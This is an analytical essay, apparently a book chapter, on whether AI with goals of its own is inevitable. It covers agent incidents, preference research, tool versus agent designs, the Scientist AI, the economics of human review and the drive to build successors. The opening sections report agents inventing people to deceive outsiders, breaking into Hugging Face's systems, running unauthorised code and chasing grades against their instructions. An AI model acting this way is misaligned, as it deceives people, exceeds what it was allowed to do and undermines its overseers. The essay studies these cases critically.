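AISI's agents disobeyed less clearly than OpenAI's. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. It isn't certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or whether they thought it was all an exercise. AISI believes they were trying to complete the task. An error in the instructions made some runs look impossible without going out of bounds, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed.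 This case differs from OpenAI's because it involved deception. The agent invented people without being asked to, because that seemed a way to make progress. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of thing "genie behavior". The term fits a system that does what someone asked in a way that person would have forbidden.

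### Whether models have stable preferences

Incidents show what agents did under unusual pressure. Researchers have also studied whether models have lasting preferences, which they would need in order to have goals of their own.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew up 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They presented these in pairs to 23 language models and asked which of the two each model would prefer. Models sometimes choose differently when the same options come in the opposite order, so the researchers asked both ways and combined the answers into a probability. They then tried to fit the choices to a single scale. Each outcome *x* gets an average value μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistency, and the probability that the model prefers *x* to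 *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two outcomes have the same average value, the formula gives one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the first outcome pulls ahead. When the formula predicts a model's choices well, the model is behaving as if it ranked all the outcomes on one scale.

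Mazeika and colleagues found that the larger models' preferences fitted a consistent ranking well. They also looked for circular preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a holiday, the holiday to a bicycle and the bicycle to the parrot. Random choices would produce a circle in a quarter of all such triples, compared with less than 1% for the largest models. The researchers conclude that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". Some of these values were unwelcome, and in some cases a model valued itself above humans.

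This is good evidence that the answers follow a consistent ranking, but weaker evidence of goals, because the models only stated preferences and never had to act on them or give anything up. As in Porter's experiment, the answers may only reflect the training text, since people also rank outcomes fairly consistently, with health above illness and peace above war. Combining answers from both orders of the options can also hide instability. A model that always chose the first option would look indifferent between the two, though it was actually responding to their position.

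Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found such instability, reporting in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the cultural values models seem to hold can shift considerably with the format of the questions. The two findings are compatible, since a model may rank outcomes consistently when the questions keep one form but rank them differently when the form changes. A person's goals vary with wording too, but someone who wants to be a doctor will still want that if the layout of a questionnaire changes.

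*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, criticises how researchers study whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals. It compares their work to 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. The ape researchers were fond of striking anecdotes, read human abilities into their animals and lacked a clear theory of what would count as success. The same warning applies to the Hugging Face transcripts. When an agent finds the message board and writes "OH MY GOD!", the exclamation is vivid but provides very little evidence about the agent's goals.

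### What the agents were after

The simplest explanation of both incidents, that the agents pursued an assigned goal by means nobody wanted, accounts for most of what they did. Nearly all the discussion on OpenAI's message board arose from the unsolved tasks. The agent that had organised much of the earlier work there apparently lost interest in Hugging Face once the search turned up no link to the programs it was trying to break into. However, the goal the agents pursued was not exactly the one OpenAI assigned. OpenAI asked them to break into a program in one particular way, but they pursued a passing grade, even when that conflicted with the instructions, because training had rewarded grades.

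Imitation may explain some of the rest. Language models have learned from many stories about hackers and rebellious machines, and agents that call themselves a "collective" and talk of sacrifice may be following those plots. This would explain their tone better than their success, because they found previously unknown security weaknesses, which they can't have copied from a story. Imitation also wouldn't make the attack on Hugging Face any less harmful.

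The agents that gave up their own chances to help others come closest to having goals that nobody assigned, though not very close. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An agent with firm aims of its own would be harder to lead. This one resembles the AI in Anthropic's office shop, which staff talked into giving discounts.

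Experiments could distinguish between these explanations. If agents break rules only to complete their task, they should mostly stop when the task is solvable or when they can safely report that it isn't, though AISI's runs already suggest that some would continue. If they are acting out a story, their behaviour should change when someone rewrites the task to sound less like a story but keeps the difficulty and rewards the same.

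If a system had a goal of its own, it would pursue that goal across unrelated tasks, even when this made it worse at them. Suppose one copy of a shop agent is told to make a profit, another to give the stock to charity and a third to close the shop down. If all three quietly set money aside for extra computing power, and kept doing so after their work was finished and the owner had told them to stop, their instructions couldn't explain it. Neither incident provides such evidence. The investigators weren't asked whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder lists both among the questions METR wants future investigations to answer. If OpenAI trained a similar model without any teamwork and that model didn't help its peers, this would show that the habit came from training on teamwork, but not whether helping peers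 had become the original model's own goal.

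## Whether useful AI has to be autonomous

OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face only because OpenAI had given them tools and let them work without anyone approving each step. A system that only answered questions could not have done it. If people can get most of what they want from AI that answers questions, the path premise is doubtful at an early step, because developing useful AI need not produce agents at all, let alone agents with a will.

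### Tools and agents

Tool AI answers or assists and leaves decisions and actions to people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained the idea with Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore. A tool and an agent can both calculate which action would do best by some measure, but the tool displays its answer, while the agent carries the action out. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate these steps in nearly all software, so even a very powerful AI could remain a tool. In the shop, a tool would report that mugs would probably earn the most at $15, and the owner would decide whether to change the price.

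The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, who quotes Karnofsky at length, argues that tools will lose to agents for two reasons. One is that people are slow. If a person's part takes a fraction *h* of the total time, and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times faster. However large *s* gets, the result never exceeds 1/*h*. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, so that it can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. If the shop's owner spends nine minutes approving an order that the AI prepares in one, a perfect AI would save one minute in ten.

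People may also stop contributing anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later they mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, Gwern says, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But chess suits his argument unusually well, because the rules never change and everyone can see who won. METR's finding that models still do worse on tasks that need judgement suggests that human review will remain useful for longer in other work.

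Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A medical trial that can stop early, or move on to the more promising treatments, yields more information from the same number of patients than one with a fixed plan. An AI that chooses its own data and experiments has a similar advantage over one that learns from whatever people give it. He also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always refrain from acting and so serve as a tool.

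The proof works only if the agent has learned when not to act, as Gwern partly acknowledges, and many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face plainly hadn't. Several of his examples also use "action" too broadly. He counts a neural network's choice of which part of a picture to focus on, but a network can do that and get better at recognising photographs without changing anything in the world. This kind of choice may well be necessary for intelligence, but that doesn't mean the system has to be able to spend a company's money or run a shop.

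### Assistants and replacements

Barnett and colleagues founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. They make the economic argument by comparing two ways to clean a room. One could give a human cleaner better equipment, such as a vacuum or a robotic arm that picks up rubbish, or build a robot that cleans the room by itself. The human cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once with no workers. The founders accept that AI will mostly assist people while its abilities are limited. But they think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job in the long run, so AI that replaces workers will beat AI that assists them.

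Robots are an understandable choice for cleaning a thousand rooms, because anyone can tell whether a room is clean and the worst likely mistake is a broken vase. A hospital has more to worry about when it chooses between a surgeon with better instruments and a robot working alone. The cleaning robots also don't decide whether the rooms should be clean, and their owner wouldn't want them to.

Luke Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that AI which helps people with their tasks might keep up with AI that replaces them. He expects a large market for assistants, because people threatened with replacement will pay to stay employable. Individuals also outnumber large companies and adopt products faster, so the makers of assistants could learn from more customers and improve more quickly. Solar panels became competitive partly because producers learned to make them more cheaply as sales grew. Drago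 also points out that AI depends on a few highly skilled people, who can choose what to work on. He thinks the choice is urgent, because people who have lost their jobs can't buy many assistants.

Drago admits that he can't guarantee any of this. In 2025 he could point to agents that stumbled over simple tasks, but agents have improved a great deal since then. Also, people who want to keep their jobs often don't get to decide. A bookkeeper may gladly pay for an assistant, but her employer will compare the cost of the bookkeeper and her assistant with the cost of an agent.

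It can be hard to distinguish AI products that assist workers from those that replace them. The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, notes in *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* that a worker might use an AI tool to find typos in marketing material or have the same tool produce all of it. The think tank concludes that policymakers can't reliably predict which technologies will replace workers. An inventor who wants to build only assistants faces the same problem.

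One of Drago's proposals is to give people AI models that share their values and know their work. He imagines billions of these models completing tasks and trading information for their users in what he calls an economy of agents. His company, Workshop Labs, is developing such models, so he has an interest in this proposal, as Mechanize has in full automation. Drago and Barnett therefore disagree more about whom the agents should work for and whether people keep a place in the economy than about whether agents will operate on their own.

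### Services and predictors

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from a large collection of services, each with a limited task. Some of these services, he argued, could help to develop new ones. A shop might use one service to forecast demand, another to draft orders and a third to check contracts, and none of them would need a goal beyond its own task.

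Someone still has to combine the results. If the owner combines them, the business moves only as fast as the owner does, and Gwern's argument applies. If the owner writes a program that passes the forecast to the ordering service and pays the supplier, the services together start to operate much like Luna. Drexler's picture still matters for the path premise, because it shows that great ability doesn't require a single system with lasting aims.

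Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to remove goals from the most capable systems. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, the means to act and goals to pursue, and that removing any one of these should prevent most of the danger. They propose a "Scientist AI" that is highly intelligent but has no goals and can only answer questions with probabilities.

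It would work in two steps. A world model proposes theories that might explain the data *D*, and gives more weight to theories that fit the data well and are short to state. An inference machine then answers a question *X* by averaging over the theories *T*:

P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *T*) × P(*T* | *D*)

where *Y* is a possible answer and the sum covers all the theories. Suppose the shop's owner asks whether the mugs will sell out this month at $15. One theory, with a weight of 0.6, blames the old price for the slow sales and gives an 80% chance. Another, with a weight of 0.4, holds that the mugs are ugly and gives 20%. The answer is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%. The system has no reason to prefer that the mugs sell.

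Ordinary language models may pick up human goals from their training text. The Scientist AI should avoid this by separating what people say from what is true. If a supplier writes that the mugs sell out everywhere, the system records that the supplier wrote this and treats whether it is true as a separate question.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, add a mathematical argument that such a system would be unlikely to develop hidden goals. Its training must never reward a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. A predictor rewarded because its forecasts led to good sales could learn to influence the owner, but one that only has to explain a fixed set of data gets no such encouragement. They also consider only harms that would take many coordinated false answers, which very few of the possible predictors would give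 by chance. Their main result is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that score about equally well on the training objective, and *C* limits how much training can increase that share. For illustration, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and his co-authors give reasons to think that both quantities are small, but they haven't measured them in a working system. They also describe what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but don't supply a finished method for it.

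LawZero (2026), the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. In July, it had received computing resources from the chipmaker Nvidia to train and test the core components at scale. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described an AI that researchers were building. Nobody yet knows whether it can match the abilities of the leading language models.

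### How a predictor becomes an agent

Someone could turn a finished Scientist AI into an agent with a short program. The program would query the system for which of several actions is most likely to raise the shop's profit, carry out that action, report the result back and repeat the process. Bengio and his co-authors raise this possibility in the 2025 paper and say that preventing it will take laws and security measures as well as technical safeguards. People have already turned ordinary language models into agents in a similar way, and Luna is one example.

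The resulting agent would get its goal from whoever wrote the program. It could still be dangerous, because an honest predictor asked for the most effective way to raise profits would include hacking a competitor in its answer if that would work. The proposed system has a guardrail that withholds answers when the predicted risk of harm is too high, but someone who wanted an unrestricted agent would try to remove it. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a planning tool might recommend being turned into an agent. If asked to make the best use of its owner's resources, it may find that it is the most valuable of them and that the best plan is to let it act, though the owner would still have to accept that plan.

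This reply shows that inventing a safe tool wouldn't be enough to keep agents out of the world. It doesn't show that intelligence turns into agency by itself, because each time someone chooses to connect the predictor to a bank account. Even the people who most want AI without goals seem to expect demand for systems that act. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a current research direction.

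### When it pays to check

Owners can also let an agent act while keeping some control over it. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, distinguish five levels of control that people can give a model. At the first, the model might write a product description that ordinary software prints. At the second, it might decide whether a complaint goes to the refunds department, and at the third, it might fill in the amount of the refund. At the fourth, it decides which step to take next and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new programs beyond any limits that people set in advance. They argue that the risk to people grows with each level and that nobody should build systems at the fifth, because they could override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. All four worked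 at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked the following year.

Whether owners will keep that control depends partly on what it costs. If a human reviewer catches every error, review saves money when the agent's error rate multiplied by the cost of an error is more than the price of the review. Suppose an agent gets 2% of tasks wrong and each review costs $50. If an error costs $1,000, the expected loss without review is 0.02 × $1,000, or $20 a task, so the owner saves money by skipping the review. If an error costs $10,000, the expected loss is $200, and review saves the owner an average of $150 a task. The table gives the expected loss per unreviewed task.

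| Error rate | An error costs $1,000 | An error costs $10,000 | An error costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20 | $200 | $2,000 |
| 0.5% | $5 | $50 | $500 |
| 0.1% | $1 | $10 | $100 |

As agents improve, owners have less reason to check them. If a review costs $50 and an agent makes mistakes on 2% of tasks, review is worthwhile for any task where a mistake would cost more than $2,500. At an error rate of 0.1%, the threshold rises to $50,000. But some tasks will always be worth checking, and a more reliable agent tends to get more important work. For example, an owner who has let an agent order mugs for a year may then let it negotiate the lease.

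Real reviewers also miss errors. If the reviewer catches only one error in five, reviewing each of the $10,000 tasks at a 2% error rate costs $50 and prevents an average loss of $40. Reviewers probably get worse as errors become rarer, because it is hard to stay alert for a mistake that turns up once in a thousand tasks. The owner may then be right to stop paying for review, even though each error still costs as much.

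The calculation changes again when other people bear most of the loss. Suppose an error does $10,000 of damage but the owner pays only a tenth of it. At an error rate of 2%, the owner expects to lose $20 a task and skips the $50 review, which leaves other people with an expected loss of $180. A law that made the owner pay in full would restore the incentive to check, but only for damage the owner can afford. A company worth $10 million can't lose more than that, even if its agent does $1 billion of harm. So for the largest disasters, owners have reason to check much less than everyone else would want.

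A cheap automatic reviewer might help, and LawZero hopes that the Scientist AI will review other companies' agents. If it could check a task for $1 and catch the same errors as a human reviewer, checking the $10,000 tasks would be worth the money until the error rate fell to 0.01%. But owners would then have even less need for a human reviewer, so an AI designed as an alternative to agents could lead people to leave more agents running unattended. That might still be worthwhile if the automatic reviewer were reliable.

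### How much people still check

McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on their earnings stayed at 37%. Many large companies must therefore be adopting agents in the hope of profits that haven't appeared yet.

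People often still supervise the AI agents they adopt. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. In *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the news site Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had still needed human intervention. Anthropic said the same month that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. These companies probably know more than anyone about getting agents to work alone, so intervention may be at least as common elsewhere. It is harder to know how careful the supervision is. Gwern cites signs that military drone operators under pressure were turning into "rubberstamps",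 and an office worker with two hundred approvals to get through in a morning might also approve them without checking.

### What buyers would want

The pressures that Gwern and Barnett describe give businesses a reason to let an agent operate autonomously, working faster, longer and with fewer interruptions, at least where mistakes do little harm or the harm falls on someone else. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because customers want it and it makes business sense.

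But a customer who pays for an agent wants it to pursue the customer's goals. The owner of the shop would be pleased if the agent found a better supplier without being asked. If it stopped selling a profitable line because it had come to disapprove of the goods, she would complain to the developer or switch to a competitor's agent. She wants the agent to use its initiative in pursuing her goals, but not to replace them with its own. Competition should favor developers who sell agents like that and, if anything, discourage autonomous agents that choose their own goals, at least when customers notice.

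Some people may want machines with aims of their own. Bengio and his co-authors mention well-meaning people who would like a more humanlike companion and might give an AI a drive to preserve itself, as well as people who would be glad to see AI replace humanity. Even a few such buyers and builders could matter. But the argument about cleaning rooms doesn't explain their wishes, and it would be just as sound if they didn't exist.

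An AI could have free will in List's sense and still serve someone else's aims, so this kind of free will could arise without any customer asking for it. To defend the path premise for an AI that sets its own aims, one has to argue either that training will produce such aims by accident or that enough people want to create them.

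## The human drive to build and to surpass itself

Most customers want machines that serve them, so anyone who deliberately builds an AI with aims of its own probably has some other motive. The drive premise supplies one, that people have a lasting drive to build things that surpass them. It runs together four claims, and the evidence for some is much better than for others:

- Individuals enjoy exploring things and getting good at them.
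- Human cultures accumulate techniques over the generations.
- People want to exceed their own limits.
- People want to make successors, or are bound to make them whether they want to or not.

### Curiosity and the ratchet

The psychologist Robert Woodworth said he borrowed the word "drive" from mechanics, where it means the supply of energy that puts a machine in motion (quoted in Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019). Many psychologists of the 1930s and 1940s thought that all motivation came from the need to relieve discomfort, such as hunger. Deci and Ryan (2000) explain that this theory couldn't account for curiosity or play. Monkeys, for example, will take a mechanical puzzle apart again and again without any reward.

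In a 1959 paper, when psychoanalysts were explaining most behaviour by sex and aggression, the American psychologist Robert White proposed that people and animals also want to affect their surroundings and become competent at dealing with them. Harvard Department of Psychology's *Robert Winthrop White* describes the paper as his most famous contribution. Woodworth had earlier called something similar the "pleasure of being a cause". Babies who drop a spoon again and again seem to show this motive. But monkeys enjoy puzzles too, and they have never built a machine, so this motive can't explain technology by itself.

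Cumulative culture explains much more. In *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) say it has four requirements: someone changes a behaviour, others learn the change, the change improves performance, and these steps repeat. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, but no meerkat improves on the technique. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared the human process to a ratchet, which turns forward without slipping back. A group can therefore know more than any of its members. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes a BaYaka population in Congo whose members together knew 32 medicinal plants, though no individual knew them all.

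People can build on each other's improvements without wanting to surpass themselves, or even understanding what they are doing. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* describes laboratory experiments in which chains of participants passed a technique along and improved it just by copying the more successful versions, without knowing why the improvements worked.

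The ratchet can also slip. In a model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, each of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most do worse, but a few improve on the original by luck or error. The average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short and β is how much the copies vary. If α is five times β, the skill survives in a group of about 83 learners. A harder skill, for which α is seven times β, needs about 616. Henrich used the model to explain why people in Tasmania seem to have lost some techniques after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia, though archaeologists dispute how much they lost and why. Everyone in the model always tries to match the best, so a group can lose its technology without losing any of its ambition.

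People try to exceed their own limits when they train for marathons or buy reading glasses. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Richard Sutton's view that people will inevitably use technology to increase their abilities. But someone who buys glasses wants to see better themselves. In *After Life*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) finds it disappointing to imagine living a very long time only to have ultra-intelligent machines explain their discoveries to us in baby talk. He wanted to join the machines and looked for ways to do so. The desire to exceed human limits can therefore be a reason not to want to be succeeded by a machine.

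### Successors, from Butler to Miessler

The idea that people are making their own successors is older than the computer. Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, made the argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper in 1863. He suggested that machines evolve as animals do, except that usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. For example, he wrote that watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive them to extinction. He thought people were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and that it was "simply a question of time" before people became to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

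Butler was at least half joking, and he ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed. He added that if this was impossible, people were already slaves. His argument doesn't assume that people want to be surpassed, because they improve each machine for its usefulness to them. He also imagined that the machines that would succeed us and rule the world would be perfectly calm, with no ambition or wants, and so wouldn't have much of a will.

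I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, gave the idea its best-known modern form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. Good predicted that this would more likely than not happen within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth, a website that collects quotations.

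Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, restores a condition of Good's that people often leave out, that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good began his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building the machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among papers kept by Good's assistant, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover, and he called us lemmings. So in 1965 he thought people should build the machine because they needed it, but by 1998 he expected them to build it because they were competing, and neither time did he rely mainly on a desire to be surpassed.

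Moravec and Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, appeal to evolution. Moravec thought that culture had long been passing out of our genes and into books, computers and machines. Once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture would no longer need us, and the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny", as quoted by organism.earth. He supported this with an estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain. The retina sends out about a million signals ten times a second, and a computer needs at least a hundred instructions to reproduce each one, which makes a billion instructions a second. He took the whole brain to be 10,000 times as demanding and arrived at ten trillion. From the falling price of computing, he expected a personal computer to reach that figure in about forty years. Home computers with good graphics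 cards did so in the 2010s, but culture still depended on people. Moravec knew that fast hardware wouldn't be enough, and had also allowed decades for developing the software.

Kelly calls all technologies taken together the "technium". In *What Technology Wants* (Kelly and Myers, 2010), the transcript of a talk about his book of that name, he says the technium wants things only as a plant wants light, leaning toward them without awareness. He thinks it has a slight but growing autonomy. He also says, according to organism.earth, that nobody can stop new technologies from evolving "but the character of each technology is up to us". If so, AI might be inevitable, but people could still decide whether it has goals of its own.

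A reviewer in American Scientist listed Kelly's main propositions, including that technology has its own trajectory and that the sequence of its forms is inevitable, and was not convinced that any of them was true. Zimmerman (2026), a founder of an AI company, recalls the biologist Jerry Coyne's objection that biological evolution depends on chance. Kelly partly answers this by pointing out that eyes evolved independently about thirty times. But as far as anyone knows, human-level language evolved only once, and it is hard to say in advance whether a machine with a will would be a recurring development, like eyes, or a rare one, like language.

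Sutton comes closest to claiming that a lasting human drive leads to successors. In his conversation with Patel, he said that people have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves and to think better, and that AI is a great success in this effort. From the point of view of the universe, he said, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings that can design others. But people can want to understand how intelligence works without wanting to hand the world over to it, just as a doctor can study a virus without wanting it to spread.

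Daniel Miessler relies most openly on the human drive to build. In his view, chance determines which branches of the tech tree people explore first, but flint and tinder are only a few steps from neural implants and uploaded minds. He weakens his claim a good deal by adding that we won't stop "unless something stops us", and he doesn't say what could. If a law or treaty could stop us, then the outcome he calls inevitable depends on nobody intervening.

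### Shame and self-interest

The German philosopher Günther Anders explained the wish for better-than-human machines less flatteringly. In 1942 he visited a technology exhibition in California with a friend, who hid his hands behind his back when the machines were demonstrated. Anders thought the friend was ashamed of his clumsy, perishable body next to such precise equipment. In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956) he called this feeling "Promethean shame", the embarrassment of having been born instead of manufactured. People who feel it may try to become more like their products, or defer to them. Moravec similarly finds fault with the human body when he complains that protein and neurons are poor materials for a life in space.

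Anders's observation of one friend's hands is weak evidence about humanity, but he shows that the same conduct can come from opposite feelings. Two engineers may work on the same machine, one because she is proud of what people can do and the other because he thinks people are not good enough. We can't conclude from their work alone that a drive to surpass ourselves motivates them.

Other critics suspect that talk of human nature protects particular people. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote in 1976 that the myth of inevitability eases the conscience, because those who believe it no longer feel responsible. Miessler, who has no AI laboratory to defend, welcomes that relief from blame, but a company benefits more from it. A company can defend its work more easily by saying that humanity is building superintelligence than by saying that the company is building it and expects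 to be paid. A convenient belief can still be true, but the suspicion is a reason to ask who "we" are when someone says that we will never stop.

### Why the drive doesn't select this machine

In Woodworth's mechanical sense, a drive supplies energy, and something else determines how it is used. People find the pleasure of mastering things in gardening, practising the violin and writing computer viruses, so this pleasure doesn't particularly favour building artificial minds. It may even be a reason not to build them. Good described the ultraintelligent machine as the last invention people need to make, a prospect that would disappoint someone who loves inventing. People still play chess although computers can beat all of them, presumably because they enjoy playing well more than they enjoy the existence of good moves.

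A drive that has always been part of human nature also can't explain why innovation sped up when it did. Early humans made similar stone hand axes for more than a million years. Our own species is roughly 300,000 years old and didn't farm for most of that time. Kelly himself describes 10,000 years of slow development followed by 200 years of rapid growth. A defender can fairly answer that anything that compounds looks flat at first, because inventors with few techniques have little to combine. But this explains the acceleration by the growing stock of techniques and, Henrich would add, the size of the population, rather than by the drive.

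People also want to be safe and to stay in control. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely US voters surveyed in June wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. That is hard to reconcile with wanting a machine that nobody can overrule. Majorities in both parties also preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed Americans about expert-level and superhuman AI. Majorities thought the benefits were a good reason to develop it and the risks were a good reason not to. People who knew more about AI were even more likely to see the risks as a good reason not to develop it. About two-thirds thought advanced AI would probably do significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. The institute concluded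 that Americans want superhuman AI regulated or prohibited, and it saw a "clear disconnect" between those wishes and the stated mission of the leading AI companies.

Both organisations have a cause to promote, and the phrase "without proper safeguards" makes worried answers more likely. But other pollsters have found similar concern. In an Economist/YouGov poll, 71% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled after improving for two years, especially among young adults. All these polls are American, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still want it to arrive eventually.

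Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans were using AI more even as their opinion of it worsened. Their increased use shows that they want help with tasks such as shortening emails, but not that they want to create a successor to humans.

The polls count against the idea that humanity as a whole wants to be surpassed. But the public may not get its way, because a few firms build the most capable models and don't need most people to share their ambitions. Someone who believes in inevitability can therefore drop the claim that the drive is universal and argue that a few determined people are enough. That may be right, but the argument then depends on whether anyone can stop those people rather than on human nature.

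Sutton has particular reason to take the polls seriously, because he told Patel that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people, and called this a very important point. If most people don't want a successor, it is hard to see how succession could be voluntary unless its supporters first persuade them.

### What remains after profit and rivalry

If nobody felt any urge to surpass humanity, companies would still build shop agents and coding agents as long as AI made money and states feared falling behind one another. An agent that works all night is valuable to its owner, whether or not the owner cares about humanity's future. If many people felt the urge but AI brought neither profit nor military advantage, some would continue the work as a hobby. Their progress would be far slower, because few enthusiasts could pay for the computing resources needed to train the largest models.

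Profit and rivalry explain most of the current speed and scale of AI development, but curiosity explains more about how it began. Researchers worked on neural networks for decades when there was little money in them, and I. J. Good wrote about an intelligence explosion long before anyone could profit from one. Without these people, companies might have had nothing to scale up. An interest in how learning works was enough to motivate the researchers, and many of them probably did not want to create an artificial successor.

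The market gives developers little reason to build a machine with a will of its own, so the desire to create a successor may matter most for this kind of machine. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that Sutton considers it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves and thinks people shouldn't resist the rise of AI. A developer who agreed might give a system its own goals so that it would be free, even if it sold badly. But there is no good evidence that the desire to create a successor is universal. It appears in a small number of writers and researchers, several of whom had doubts. Moravec wrote that people could guide evolution "if we choose", and Good came to fear the machine he had once thought necessary.

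### Explaining a wish and justifying it

White's theory may explain why an engineer stays up all night with a model that has just learned something new, but it gives her no reason to release the model. Evolution also gave people a taste for sugar, and that doesn't make sugar good for them. To justify a wish, someone has to show that fulfilling it would be good, or at least permissible, for the people it affects.

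Kelly does offer such a reason. He says we have an obligation to increase the number of technologies because each one lets more people use their talents. Mozart's gifts would have been lost if he had been born before the piano and the symphony. This argument would work just as well if people had no innate drive to invent. But it supports technologies that give people more ways to use their talents, so a machine that composed all the music would need a separate defence.

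The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought modern technology required a new kind of duty. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that people must act so that genuine human life can continue on Earth. Future people can't bargain with us or give us anything in return, so he modeled this duty on a parent's duty to a newborn, whose helplessness is enough to create a claim to care. He also held that a person may gamble with her own life but not with humanity's existence, and that when the stakes are that high, people should give predictions of disaster more weight than predictions of bliss.

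Sutton also uses the comparison with children, but for him the machines are the children. He says we can choose whether to be proud of them or horrified, and he warns against feeling entitled to a good position because we were here first. Patel replied that kinship isn't much comfort, since Nazis were human and nobody would gladly hand them the future. Jonas would probably have added that calling a machine our child doesn't cancel what we owe to the human children who will have to live with it.

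Jonas's rule is less decisive when both building and not building risk disaster. In 1965 Good believed that people would perish without an ultraintelligent machine, so Jonas's rule might have required him to build one. By 1998 he feared that the machine would destroy us, and the same rule would have forbidden it. Which fear was better founded depends on what such a machine would do and what other help people have, and studying the human drive to build can't settle either question.

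## What "inevitable" can mean

Amodei and Miessler hedge when they call AI inevitable, but Barnett and colleagues don't. The word can stand for claims of very different strength, and the table applies four of them to an AI with its own aims.

| Sense | The claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Someone will build it whatever anyone does | A realistic course of action that would prevent it |
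| Conditional | Someone will build it if technological development continues | A reason to think development could continue for ever without producing it |
| Probable | Someone will very likely build it by a stated date, such as 2100 | Evidence of slow progress or weak demand, or the date passing without it |
| Costly to prevent | People could prevent it, but only at a price they wouldn't accept | An affordable way to prevent it |

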